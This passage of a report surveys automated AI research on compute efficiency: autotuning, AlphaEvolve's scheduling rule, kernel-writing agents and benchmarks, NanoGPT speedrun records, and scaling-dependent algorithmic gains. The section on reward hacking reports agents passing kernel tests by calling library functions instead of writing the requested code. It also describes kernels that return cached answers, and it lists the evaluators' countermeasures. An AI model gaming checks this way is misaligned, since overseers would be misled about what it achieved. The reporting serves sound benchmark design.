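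More searching among existing options therefore looks like it would bring modest gains, which shrink as compilers improve. Two types of TPU gained less from CATWILD than others, mainly because XLA's cost models already suited them better. Google also builds some of the tuner's discoveries into XLA's defaults, which leaves less for the next search to find. Larger gains are possible where a language model can change things that older tools held fixed, as with the attention kernel, but each gain applies to only part of the system.

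A fair test would run an autotuner until it stopped improving, then let a language model edit the code. AlphaEvolve's published gains on compiled code are measured against experts' rules or a compiler's normal output, so they may include speedups that older tools could have found. Forecasters should also subtract what companies already get from those tools. For a company with its own version of CATWILD, the first 5–15% isn't a gain from automated research by language models.

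### The scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's compute

Borg, Google's data-centre scheduler, must place each job on a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. A machine whose memory is full can't accept another job, even if half its processors are idle. Engineers call those idle processors stranded resources, and improving the compiled code doesn't put them to use. Avoiding stranded resources is a version of the bin-packing problem in which each item has two sizes and both must fit.

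AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was already using and found a short replacement. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a new job would take, and m the fraction of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a score of

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and, other objectives aside, Borg picks the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and equal 2 only when c and m are the same. The rule therefore prefers machines where the job would use up processors and memory in equal proportion.

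Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 8 processors and 128 gigabytes free, so m is 0.125 and the score is about −4.9. Borg would choose A, which leaves 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, enough for another identical job. Choosing B would leave 112 gigabytes of memory with only 4 processors to use it.

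Google scored the candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search hadn't seen. It did better than the existing rule, so Google introduced it across the whole fleet. The 0.7% figure is an average of measurements taken after that, which agreed with the simulator. Because Google measured the gain in the full system, the evidence is stronger than for most results in this field. Novikov and colleagues also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have used a neural network for the scoring. They chose AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

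In a fleet of a million servers, recovering 0.7% of capacity equals adding 7,000 servers without having to buy, house or power them. A company with 100 servers would gain less than one, which would hardly cover the cost of the simulator. The benefit for AI training is harder to judge because the scheduling rule considers only processors and memory, so much of the recovered capacity may be in general-purpose servers rather than TPUs.

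The gain has also continued without growing. Google still gave the figure as 0.7% in December 2025, when it offered the system to customers in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Further improvement may depend on giving the scheduler new information. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes another method, now running on Borg, that predicts when each virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others) will shut down and groups those likely to finish at about the same time, so that whole servers become free. AlphaEvolve couldn't have found this method by rearranging c and m, because neither contains information about how long a job will last.

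## Writing faster GPU kernels

An autotuner picks among options that engineers have already listed. An agent that writes kernels can also change the algorithm and how data moves through the chip, so it can find speedups that an autotuner can't, but it can also break the program in more ways.

### One kernel, from specification to submission

*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on writing 26 kernels. One of these is for Muon, an optimiser that rescales the matrix of proposed weight changes at each training step so that no direction dominates.

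The task files define the calculation in slow but correct code, written in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks. One workload has 32 matrices, each with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. After scaling a matrix X, the code repeats two lines five times:

R = X Xᵀ

new X = (aI + bR + cR²) X

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix, and a, b and c are numbers that the task supplies for each step. R is a smaller, square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. The agent works on the kernel in a loop:

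1. It drafts the kernel by filling in an empty function, using a GPU language named Triton.
2. It compiles the draft and submits it. The evaluator runs the kernel on every workload and compares the output with the slow code's output, within a set tolerance.
3. The evaluator times the kernel over repeated calls that last at least a second.
4. The agent runs a profiler, a tool that records what holds the kernel back, such as memory traffic or idle arithmetic units.
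5. It revises the code and returns to step 2.

The agent has 350 turns, and the fastest version that passed every check becomes its entry.

The expert implementation reorganises those two lines, whereas an agent could just tune them as they are. Each step multiplies the large matrix twice, so the slow code performs ten large multiplications. But multiplying X by one square matrix and then by another gives the same result as multiplying the two square matrices together and applying the product to X once. The expert version therefore mostly multiplies square matrices and needs only four large multiplications. It restarts after the second step to stop rounding errors from building up, and without that restart it would need even fewer. The number of square multiplications rises from five to about fourteen, but the total arithmetic falls by about a fifth. The square matrices are also symmetric,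 apart from rounding, so the kernel can compute one half of a product and copy it into the other.

### Where the speed comes from

*EGG* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that works in the same order as experts, settling the structure of the algorithm before tuning the code for the chip.

Fusion is the main structural change, and attention is the standard example. A plain implementation uses three kernels. The first compares every token with every other and produces an N × N table of scores, the second turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the third uses the weights to combine information from the tokens. Writing the table to main memory and reading it back between kernels adds 4N² memory accesses. For 8,192 tokens and 16-bit numbers, that is about 537 million bytes, or 0.16 milliseconds on an H100. This happens for every attention head, and a large model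 can have thousands of heads. FlashAttention, a kernel that human researchers designed, keeps running totals so that it can process the table one tile at a time without storing the whole table.

Tuning for the chip starts with dividing the result into tiles that its cores can compute in parallel. Larger tiles reuse more data, but there are fewer of them to share among the cores. A result with 4,096 rows and columns divides into 1,024 tiles of 128 × 128 but only 64 tiles of 512 × 512, which would leave more than half of an H100's 132 cores idle. The layout of data in memory also matters, because the chip can fetch neighbouring numbers together. A good kernel loads the next tile of input while still computing with the current one.

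Lower precision can speed up a kernel further. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory traffic, and many chips also do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. But lower precision changes the output by more than the slight rounding differences a new tile size causes, so the evaluator needs a rule for how much error is acceptable.

Matrix multiplication is probably the most heavily tuned kernel, but two results suggest it can still be made faster. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that better tiling alone cut its running time by 6.55% on Huawei's Ascend chips. *CUDA-L2* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write matrix multiplication kernels. Across 1,000 matrix shapes on the A100, its kernels were 11.4% faster than Nvidia's autotuned library and 22% faster than PyTorch's usual routine. The comparison with Nvidia's library is close to a fair test of whether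 language models can find gains after autotuning, and it suggests they can find about 10%. However, the A100 dates from 2020, and the result may not carry over to newer chips.

### Why fewer operations need not mean a faster chip

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. The result settled a question that had been open for 56 years, but it does little to make GPU kernels faster. It removes 2% of the multiplications, and it relies on complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so the method saves nothing on the real-valued matrices in a language model. A GPU's matrix units also multiply small blocks by a fixed method that software can't change.

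The same caution applies to the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. In 2026, OpenAI published algorithms that compute it with fewer operations. The usual fast method takes about 5n log₂ n operations for n complex numbers, or about 105 million FLOP for a million numbers. Reading the input and writing the output at 32-bit precision moves about 17 million bytes, which gives an intensity of roughly 6 FLOP per byte. An H100 needs about 20 FLOP per byte to keep its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic units busy, so the transform is memory-bound, and cutting its operations by a tenth would not change its running time. Language models also spend little time on Fourier transforms.

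Using fewer operations speeds up the Muon kernel because its large multiplications are compute-bound and the smaller ones that replace them run on the same matrix units.

### Gains in production

AlphaEvolve's best-known kernel result is a tiling rule that made one of Gemini's training kernels 23% faster without reducing the amount of arithmetic. The rule only decides how to divide the matrices, so Novikov and colleagues could be sure that the kernel still computed the correct output.

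A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time. The speedup cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the kernel accounted for about 5% of the run (0.01 / 0.19). The saving is still worthwhile, because 1% of a ninety-day run on 10,000 chips is nearly a day, or 216,000 chip-hours.

Meta's figures are much larger. The company's KernelEvolve system writes kernels for the models that choose which advertisements to show. It organizes candidate kernels in a tree and creates new ones by refining a parent, borrowing from siblings, or starting over when the search stalls. It adds the profiler's findings and relevant pages from a library of chip manuals to the next prompt. The manuals are essential for MTIA, Meta's own chip, because no public language model has been trained on code for it.

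Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that new kernels let one advertising model serve over 60% more requests in the same time on Nvidia GPUs. The baseline was reasonably strong, since it already used PyTorch's compiler and the chip makers' libraries. On MTIA, Meta's own AI chip, another advertising model trained over 25% faster. If throughput is inversely proportional to running time, the kernels Meta replaced had taken up at least 37.5% of the first model's running time and at least 20% of the second's.

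The advertising models have this much to gain because they contain many operations that nobody had tuned. Their pipelines use more than 200 kinds of data preparation alone, and the standard libraries cover few of them. According to the accompanying paper, *KernelEvolve* (2025), an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one type of chip, and a new generation of chips makes the work obsolete after 12 to 18 months. There are thousands of combinations of kernel and chip, so experts never optimised most of them.

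Sometimes having any kernel at all is valuable. If an operation has no kernel for Meta's MTIA chips, Meta may have to run it on separate servers and send the results across the network. In one deployment, this raised the response time for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Even a mediocre kernel would have avoided most of that delay.

Each of Meta's two percentages is for a single model that the company chose to publicise, so they don't show how much KernelEvolve saves across all of Meta's chips. Meta has given no fleet-wide figure like Google's 0.7% saving from scheduling.

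### Anthropic's code-speed test

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

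The 52× can't be carried over to a real training run, as Anthropic points out, because a speedup depends on how slow the starting code was. If the fastest possible version of a program takes one second, an engineer who starts from a version that takes a minute can achieve 60×, while one who starts from a version that takes three seconds can achieve only 3× with the same final program. Unless Claude also reduced the amount of arithmetic, a 52× speedup means that the starting code used less than 2% of the hardware's peak rate. A large training run that already uses 40% of its hardware's peak rate could speed up by at most 2.5×.

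Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme example in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*. The team, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, entered a kernel-writing contest, and one of its kernels was 21,078 times as fast as the PyTorch reference but 13.7 times as fast as the contest organisers' baseline.

Anthropic's test is more useful for comparing models, because the starting code stays the same. Claude's final program in April 2026 was about 17 times as fast as the one from eleven months earlier, and 13 times as fast as what a skilled person would produce in a morning or a full working day. The test doesn't measure how far that person would get in a month, which is closer to the time engineers spend on the kernels of a large training run.

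### From single kernels to whole models

For a while, researchers compared kernel-writing agents mainly on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that measures speed against PyTorch. Clark writes in *Import AI 439* that the best model scored 4% on the hardest tasks when the benchmark appeared in February 2025. KernelEvolve was passing all 250 by the end of that year. The results aren't strictly comparable, since the first came from a single model and the second from a large search system, but KernelBench no longer separates the best agents.

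*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test. It measured speed against the kernels in software that companies use to serve models, then ran real requests through 11 complete models using each agent's winning kernels. Five agents spent a total of 6,900 hours writing kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip. Four of them averaged speedups of 1.6× to 6.6× on kernels tested alone or in small groups, but no agent averaged more than 1.25× in complete models.

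The table shows results for kernels that the agents wrote separately. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. KDA and AKO add planning, profiling and review to such agents. Dr. Kernel is a language model trained specifically to write kernels.

| Agent | Speedup on whole layers, tested alone | Models that ran correctly with all winning kernels | Models that ran correctly once the faulty kernels were out | End-to-end speedup |
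|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 6.48× | 1 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 1.15× |
| Claude Code | 4.74× | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 1.09× |
| KDA | 3.05× | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 1.13× |
| Codex | 2.92× | 1 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0.96× |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.97× | 2 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0.98× |

Much of the loss came from kernels that passed their own tests and then failed inside a model. Only 22 of 110 deployments ran correctly without changes, counting a second round in which the agents wrote larger kernels on top of their finished smaller ones. Most of the failures with a known cause were conflicts with the compiler or crashes on input sizes the kernel tests had not covered. When whole-layer kernels had to run on top of the agent's own smaller kernels, 37% of the previous winners gave wrong results.

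Better evaluators could prevent much of this. In the second round, the agents produced 80 whole-layer kernels that worked in combination, up from 45 in the first. KDA's record also suggests that careful checking matters more than speed. KDA runs on the same Claude model as Claude Code and wrote slower layers, but its kernels worked in every model.

Amdahl's law accounts for the rest. A faster kernel shortens only the part of a model's running time spent in that kernel, and no evaluator can change that. An object-detection model ran up to 2.2× faster and a protein-structure model 1.7× faster, because the new kernels replaced the code where those models spent most of their time. Large language models stayed within 6% of their original speed. Engineers have put far more work into serving language models than the other types, so there was less left to improve. The 6% is therefore a better guide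 than Meta's 60% to what these agents could add at a company whose main product is a language model.

But Oliaro and colleagues tested only serving, and training uses somewhat different kernels. They also left out evolutionary search, partly because it would have multiplied the cost and partly because AlphaEvolve and KernelEvolve aren't public, so the strongest systems might have done better.

### How close the kernels come to the hardware limit

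A speedup compares one program with another. The roofline allows a comparison with the chip itself, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, used it to score kernels for the Chinese company Alibaba. They recorded what ran on clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips and turned 30 of the operations into tasks. Each kernel's score is

score = (shortest time the roofline allows) / (time the kernel takes)

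and each operation counts in proportion to the chip time it uses. Attention alone accounts for 36% of the total, and the top five operations for 64%. The best of six general agents, GPT-5.5, scored 10.7%. None of the six beat the kernels already in production on a typical operation, although Claude Opus 4.7 came within 1%.

The 10.7% figure makes the agents look further behind than they are, because Yang and colleagues required FlyDSL, a kernel language the models had hardly seen in training, so the test measured how well the agents could learn it. The production kernels are also far from the roofline. GPT-5.5's typical kernel reached about 13% of the roofline and 85% of the production kernel's speed, which would put the production kernel at roughly 15% of the roofline. That estimate is crude because it divides one median by another, and some small operations can't get near the roofline however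 well they are written. Still, it suggests that both people and agents could write faster kernels.

The agents did much worse on compute-bound operations, where the arithmetic units are the limit. Claude Opus 4.7 typically reached 21% of the roofline on memory-bound operations and 0.9% on compute-bound ones. Once a kernel is correct, saturating memory bandwidth is fairly easy, but keeping the matrix units busy takes careful tiling and scheduling. This weakness would matter more in training than in serving, because training consists largely of compute-bound work.

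Yang and colleagues then built a specialised agent. It has a library of more than 500 reference kernels and notes on optimisation, and when a search stalls, it discards the history of failed attempts and restarts from the best kernel so far. In a case study on a few operations, the agent raised one model's score from 28% to 42% and beat the hand-tuned production kernels on both attention operations. Attention uses so much chip time that a modest gain there matters more than a large one elsewhere. Making attention 1.2 times as fast would speed up the whole workload by about 6%.

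### Reward hacking and the fixes

Yang and colleagues also found that many passing entries contained little of the FlyDSL code they had asked for. A model would call PyTorch's ready-made attention function, or a compiled kernel from the chip maker's library, instead of writing an attention kernel in FlyDSL. The entry still passed because its output was correct. Kimi-K2.6 got 23 of the 30 operations fully right, but its own FlyDSL code did most of the computation in only 10. Calling a good library is sensible for a company that just wants working software, but it doesn't show that an agent can write kernels, and it doesn't provide any new speed.

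A kernel can also appear much faster than it is by storing its first answer and returning it each time the evaluator calls it again. Li and colleagues forbid this and test each kernel repeatedly on new inputs. They also scan the source code for banned calls, inspect the libraries each kernel loads and, for kernels that run on several GPUs, check that data actually moves between them. People review the entries as well.

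Yang and colleagues hid the name and origin of each production kernel so that an agent couldn't look up the answer, and measured the share of running time spent in FlyDSL. They also compared outputs on five sets of random inputs. Comparing outputs matters even when an agent isn't trying to cheat, since 257 of the 683 failures in their tests were kernels that ran without an error message but returned the wrong numbers.

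The roofline provides another check. A kernel that appears to beat it either breaks the rules or was measured incorrectly, and Yang and colleagues treat any such score as an error. Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench, which tests kernels on the B200, also scores them against the hardware's limits, so a slow baseline can't inflate its results. Even with these checks, kernels still need to be tested in a complete model. In Oliaro and colleagues' tests, one set of kernels passed every individual check but made an image generator produce only textures.

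### How much experts still add

Baidu's contest entry allows a rough comparison between agents working alone and agents with expert help. In the assisted version, agents wrote the candidate kernels, while people chose reference code, wrote instructions for profiling and testing, and approved each accepted kernel. When progress stopped, people switched models or suggested another programming language. Shui and colleagues also ran a fully autonomous system on the same five kernels, and its versions were 1.35 to 13.25 times slower than the assisted ones. Two of them were slower than the contest's baseline, one by a factor of nearly four.

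The autonomous system used different search software, so expert help may not explain the whole gap. The main models in the assisted version, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, are also several releases old. Li and colleagues provide a cleaner and more recent comparison. Each of their models wrote every kernel twice, with the same tools and number of turns. Only the second set of instructions explained the expert's design, and it included none of the expert's code. For Muon, the explanation described how to work on the small squares. Across GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, the explanations raised the average speedup from 1.69× to 2.49×, making the kernels almost one and a half times as fast.

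So the models could write much of a better design when someone described it, but often didn't find it on their own. This matters less because an expert needs to explain a design only once. Han and colleagues built the expert's order of work into their software, Yang and colleagues put reference kernels into a library, and KernelEvolve adds its own successful tricks to the notes it gives to later searches. A new chip still requires new notes. Meta's engineers now prepare the manuals for each chip and leave most of the kernel writing to KernelEvolve's search, which takes hours instead of the weeks an expert needed.

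## Training algorithms and model architectures

Training algorithms seem to have more room to improve than kernels, but they are harder to test. An agent usually has to try a new algorithm on a small model and hope the result holds for a large one.

### What counts as an algorithmic gain

Researchers can improve several parts of a training recipe besides the optimiser. The learning-rate schedule sets the size of the weight changes during a run, usually large at first and small at the end. The architecture is the arrangement of operations inside the model, such as how many layers it has and how attention works. In reinforcement learning, the recipe also includes how many attempts the model makes at each task and how the scores change the weights.

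Researchers usually judge pretraining by validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) treats the compute-efficiency gain as a function of scale, f(C). If the old training recipe needs C FLOP to reach a certain loss, the new one needs C / f(C). To find how much one component contributes, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove the component, train again and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss.

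Some experiments measure training in steps, tokens or hours instead of FLOP, and this choice can change which method looks more efficient. An optimiser that needs fewer steps still takes more hours if each step takes much longer.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. Every record comes with its code, so the contest's history is unusually complete. METR reviewed every record in April 2026. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup. The average record made training less than 5% faster.

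METR used Claude Code to help grade each record by how hard its idea was to come up with. Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch counted as shallow. Moderate ideas, such as a schedule that enlarges the batch in three phases, took some expertise to adapt. Deep ideas were new or came from an unexpected place. Muon, the optimiser described in the section on kernels, counted as a breakthrough because it was later used to train large models.

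Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a speedup of about 21×. Since speedups multiply, the deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5 in the 31× total. One shallow idea, switching to a new PyTorch library for attention, made training 30% faster. Ideas taken straight from papers or libraries contributed 6.7×, adapted ideas 3.0× and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6×. One of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, presumably because contributors had by then used up most of what they could borrow.

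Progress has also resumed after seeming to end. The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, when many techniques were already in use, and then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

This looks promising for automation, since language models are trained on the research literature and can try dozens of small changes. But the speedrun measures training time, so its gains come from faster kernels and lower-precision arithmetic as well as better algorithms. METR cites two estimates, measured from the original 2019 GPT-2, that put the improvement in FLOP efficiency alone at only about 1.6× to 1.7× a year.

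Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. Locus and Aster improved kernels. Hiverge improved how the eight GPUs share work and adjusted some of the model's internal connections. Station changed the learning-rate schedule and trained on short sequences first. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow to moderate. But recent human records look similar, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Nobody has disclosed how much compute the four systems used, how many attempts failed, or how closely people directed them.

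METR has other reservations about the speedrun as evidence. The winning idea, or the paper behind it, may already be in a model's training data. The public history omits failed ideas, whether from people or agents. Pretraining is only one part of AI research, and it isn't clear how a speedup there combines with progress elsewhere. Training a model of this size may also have little in common with training one with more than 100 billion weights.

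### Automated records

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that leading models struggled to reproduce known speedrun records even with detailed hints. Agents are now setting new records.

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits training code, runs a short experiment and keeps the edit if it lowers the loss. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran about 700 experiments on nanochat, Karpathy's code for training small chatbots. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the changes that worked adjusted attention, the starting weights, regularisation (which discourages extreme weights) and the settings of AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. The agent found about 20 improvements on a model with 12 layers, and they also worked on one with 24. Together they cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's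 level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, averaging about 0.6% per change.

The company Recursive built a system that runs many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a new NanoGPT speedrun record of 77.5 seconds. Recursive also entered the system in a contest based on autoresearch, in which the training run can last at most five minutes on one GPU. The previous best solution came from dozens of people and hundreds of agents working together. After removing some minor reward hacks from that solution, Recursive beat it by a wide margin. Most of the improvement came from combining many changes, and one of the largest was a better memory for the last few tokens.

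Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an attempt on another track of the speedrun, which counts steps and allows changes only to the optimiser, its schedule and a few related settings. Faster kernels can't help there, so the track is a cleaner test of algorithmic progress. In two weeks, Claude Code and Codex made about 10,000 training runs and beat the human record by 60 steps. The agents relied heavily on methods that people had recently posted, and humans intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

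*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Prime Intellect repeated the test in August 2026 with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a much weaker baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap.

| System | What it tried to reduce | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch (Latent Space) | Time to reach GPT-2's level | 2.02 hours | 1.80 hours | 1.12× |
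| Recursive | Time to match autoresearch's original result | Best community solution | Recursive's solution | About 1.3× |
| Recursive | NanoGPT speedrun time | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds | 1.03× |
| Claude Code, May (Prime Intellect) | Steps, from the human record | 2,990 | 2,930 | 1.02× |
| Claude Fable 5, August (Prime Intellect) | Steps, from a weaker baseline | 3,290 | 2,726 | 1.21× |

Much of the variation in gains comes from the starting point. Agents gained 2% or 3% where many people had already competed, and far more where they hadn't. Fable 5's 1.21× is the largest gain measured in steps, but people had already achieved 1.27× from the same baseline.

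None of the 153 runs in August produced a fundamentally new method, and almost every model found the same winning ideas. The better models ran better experiments by repeating borderline tests with different random starting weights, returning to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed, and removing components that no longer helped. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one noisy run or after a crash caused by their own bug. The better models' habits could be useful in larger experiments even if the speedrun recipes aren't.

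METR (2026) estimated the cost of this kind of work. Interviews with two prolific contributors implied that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, most of it spent on ideas that fail, according to The Decoder. METR then gave six models the speedrun's 78th record and measured each one's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people would achieve more for the same money. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, so even the best agents matched people only for roughly the first 1.2% of improvement. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real but modest improvements.

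These horizons are probably out of date. In Prime Intellect's August test, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap to the human record and Opus 4.8 closed 39%, while Fable 5 closed 82%. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

### From small runs to large ones

An 86-second run on eight H100s at 40% utilisation uses about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. The ninety-day, 10,000-chip run described at the start of this report uses about a hundred million times as much. The main uncertainty about automated work on training algorithms is whether gains from small runs hold at that scale.

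An earlier statistical estimate found that language-model pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They reverted parts of a small modern transformer to older versions, one at a time, including the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the method of encoding word order. Most of the newer versions had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the innovations they tested, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, improved efficiency by 7.9× at small scale. Even with published estimates for innovations they couldn't test, such as better data, the total was below 100×.

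They explain most of the shortfall by scale-dependent gains. As training compute grows, a model's loss falls towards a floor, and the distance above the floor shrinks roughly as a power of the compute. If that distance shrinks as C^(−α) for the LSTM and as C^(−β) for the transformer, the transformer's compute-efficiency gain is

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. When the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. When β is larger, the gain grows with compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year along a trend in which training compute rises 4.1× a year. That implies an exponent of about 0.35 in the formula, so every tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage about 2.2 times as large. By contrast, transformers with and without the newer components had nearly the same exponent, which suggests that those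 refinements save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

The other scale-dependent gain came from a rule for allocating compute. A developer with more compute can train a larger model or train on more tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of the increase into model size. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that model size and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The two rules perform about equally well at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the Chinchilla rule does better at larger scales. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models in the original experiments. Those experiments missed the gain and also led to a rule that wasted compute in larger runs.

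Extrapolated to the compute of a notable 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the total gain is roughly 3,360×. The transformer contributes 352×, the Chinchilla rule 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains depend on compute, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would have provided in a decade.

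These estimates rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, so a small error in either exponent would greatly change the 352× figure. The LSTM may also look worse than it should, because researchers have spent much less time learning how to scale it. Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on data, which may account for much of the measured progress, or on anything invented after 2023.

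Their result still shows that historical growth rates depend on the reference model. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but their gain over an ordinary transformer stays constant at about 2×.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes work by a University of Chicago team that divided past advances into those that help at any scale and those that need a lot of compute. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by letting parts of the attention step share data, is in the second group. It had little benefit in the small models of 2019 but became important in large ones. The team then tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three that help at any scale together gave a 3.5× training gain, while multi-query attention gave none. Published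 estimates of the transformer's gain at large scale range from 10× to 50×.

The Chicago experiments used only one model size, so the sorting relies mostly on the literature. One of the three advances behind the 3.5× figure is the kernel FlashAttention, so part of that figure is a gain in utilisation. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the transformer and its derivatives, which makes it hard to say how common such advances are.

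### Does a scale-dependent gain need scale to find it?

Both studies show that the largest past gains reached their full size only with a lot of compute, but researchers may have needed less compute to notice them. A modern transformer already had a 7.9× advantage over the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP, which would take the speedrun's eight H100s about a third of a second at 40% utilisation. An agent restricted to tiny runs could have seen that the transformer was better, though not how much its advantage would grow. But tiny runs would have shown almost no benefit from multi-query attention or the Chinchilla rule.

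There is no good answer yet to the economist's question of how many future gains resemble the transformer, but researchers can learn more by trying an idea at several sizes and extrapolating than by running a single small test. A series of runs at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP takes 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP in total, so 1% of the compute in the ninety-day run would be enough for about 280 such series. The largest test in each would still be some 30,000 times smaller than the final run. nanochat's leaderboard follows the same principle and accepts only improvements that should work across models of different depths. Karpathy expects the leading companies to have swarms of agents tune small models and then try the best ideas on larger ones.

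Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes a related objection to the Chicago team's argument. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" no longer means what it did, because a leading company's small experiment may use hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many effects that a speedrun would miss. If so, automated research inside those companies would have less trouble transferring its results to larger scales than the public records suggest, but it would have to compete with other work for scarce research compute.

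### Muon and the case for small gains

Muon shows that an idea from the speedrun can reach large models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that used it in pretraining. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. Because a person invented Muon, its success is not evidence of what agents can discover.

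It is unclear how much compute Muon saves over AdamW. *Muon* (2025) reports that it needs only 48–52% as many FLOP at every scale tested. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that models with one, two and four billion weights each needed about two billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon to reach the same loss. But at 1.2 billion weights, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) measured a saving equivalent to only about a 10% speedup for ordinary Muon, and 20–30% for a variant that controls the size of the weights. The variant's lead grew with longer training, and it also beat AdamW in a test with eight billion weights. The experimenters may have tuned AdamW more carefully in some of these comparisons than in others.

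Muon's advantage over AdamW can disappear when they are compared by training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon won every comparison with equal data, but AdamW did better on small language models when measured by training time, because Muon's own calculations took up over half of that time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generation models with up to 15 billion weights and found that Muon learned more per step at all four sizes, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner.

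Muon's overhead should be smaller in large language models. Training a layer takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, and Muon's five rounds of rescaling increase that by at most 5m/B, where m is the shorter side of the weight matrix and B is the number of tokens in a batch. This limit is 23% for a side of 768 and a batch of 16,384 tokens, but 0.5% for a side of 4,096 and a batch of four million. An agent that ranked optimisers by hours in small runs might therefore reject one that would save compute in a large run. The result for image generators shows that scale alone doesn't remove the overhead, which also depends on the code and the batch size. Faster Muon kernels, like those that Li and colleagues asked agents to write, would reduce it further, so progress on kernels can make an algorithmic gain worth using.

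The case for automated research depends more on many small ideas than on single ones like Muon. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs like the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that leading companies regularly find compute-efficiency gains of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and very occasionally 10×. A 1.2× gain every month would compound to 8.9× in a year, close to Ho's best guess of 10× a year for all software progress.

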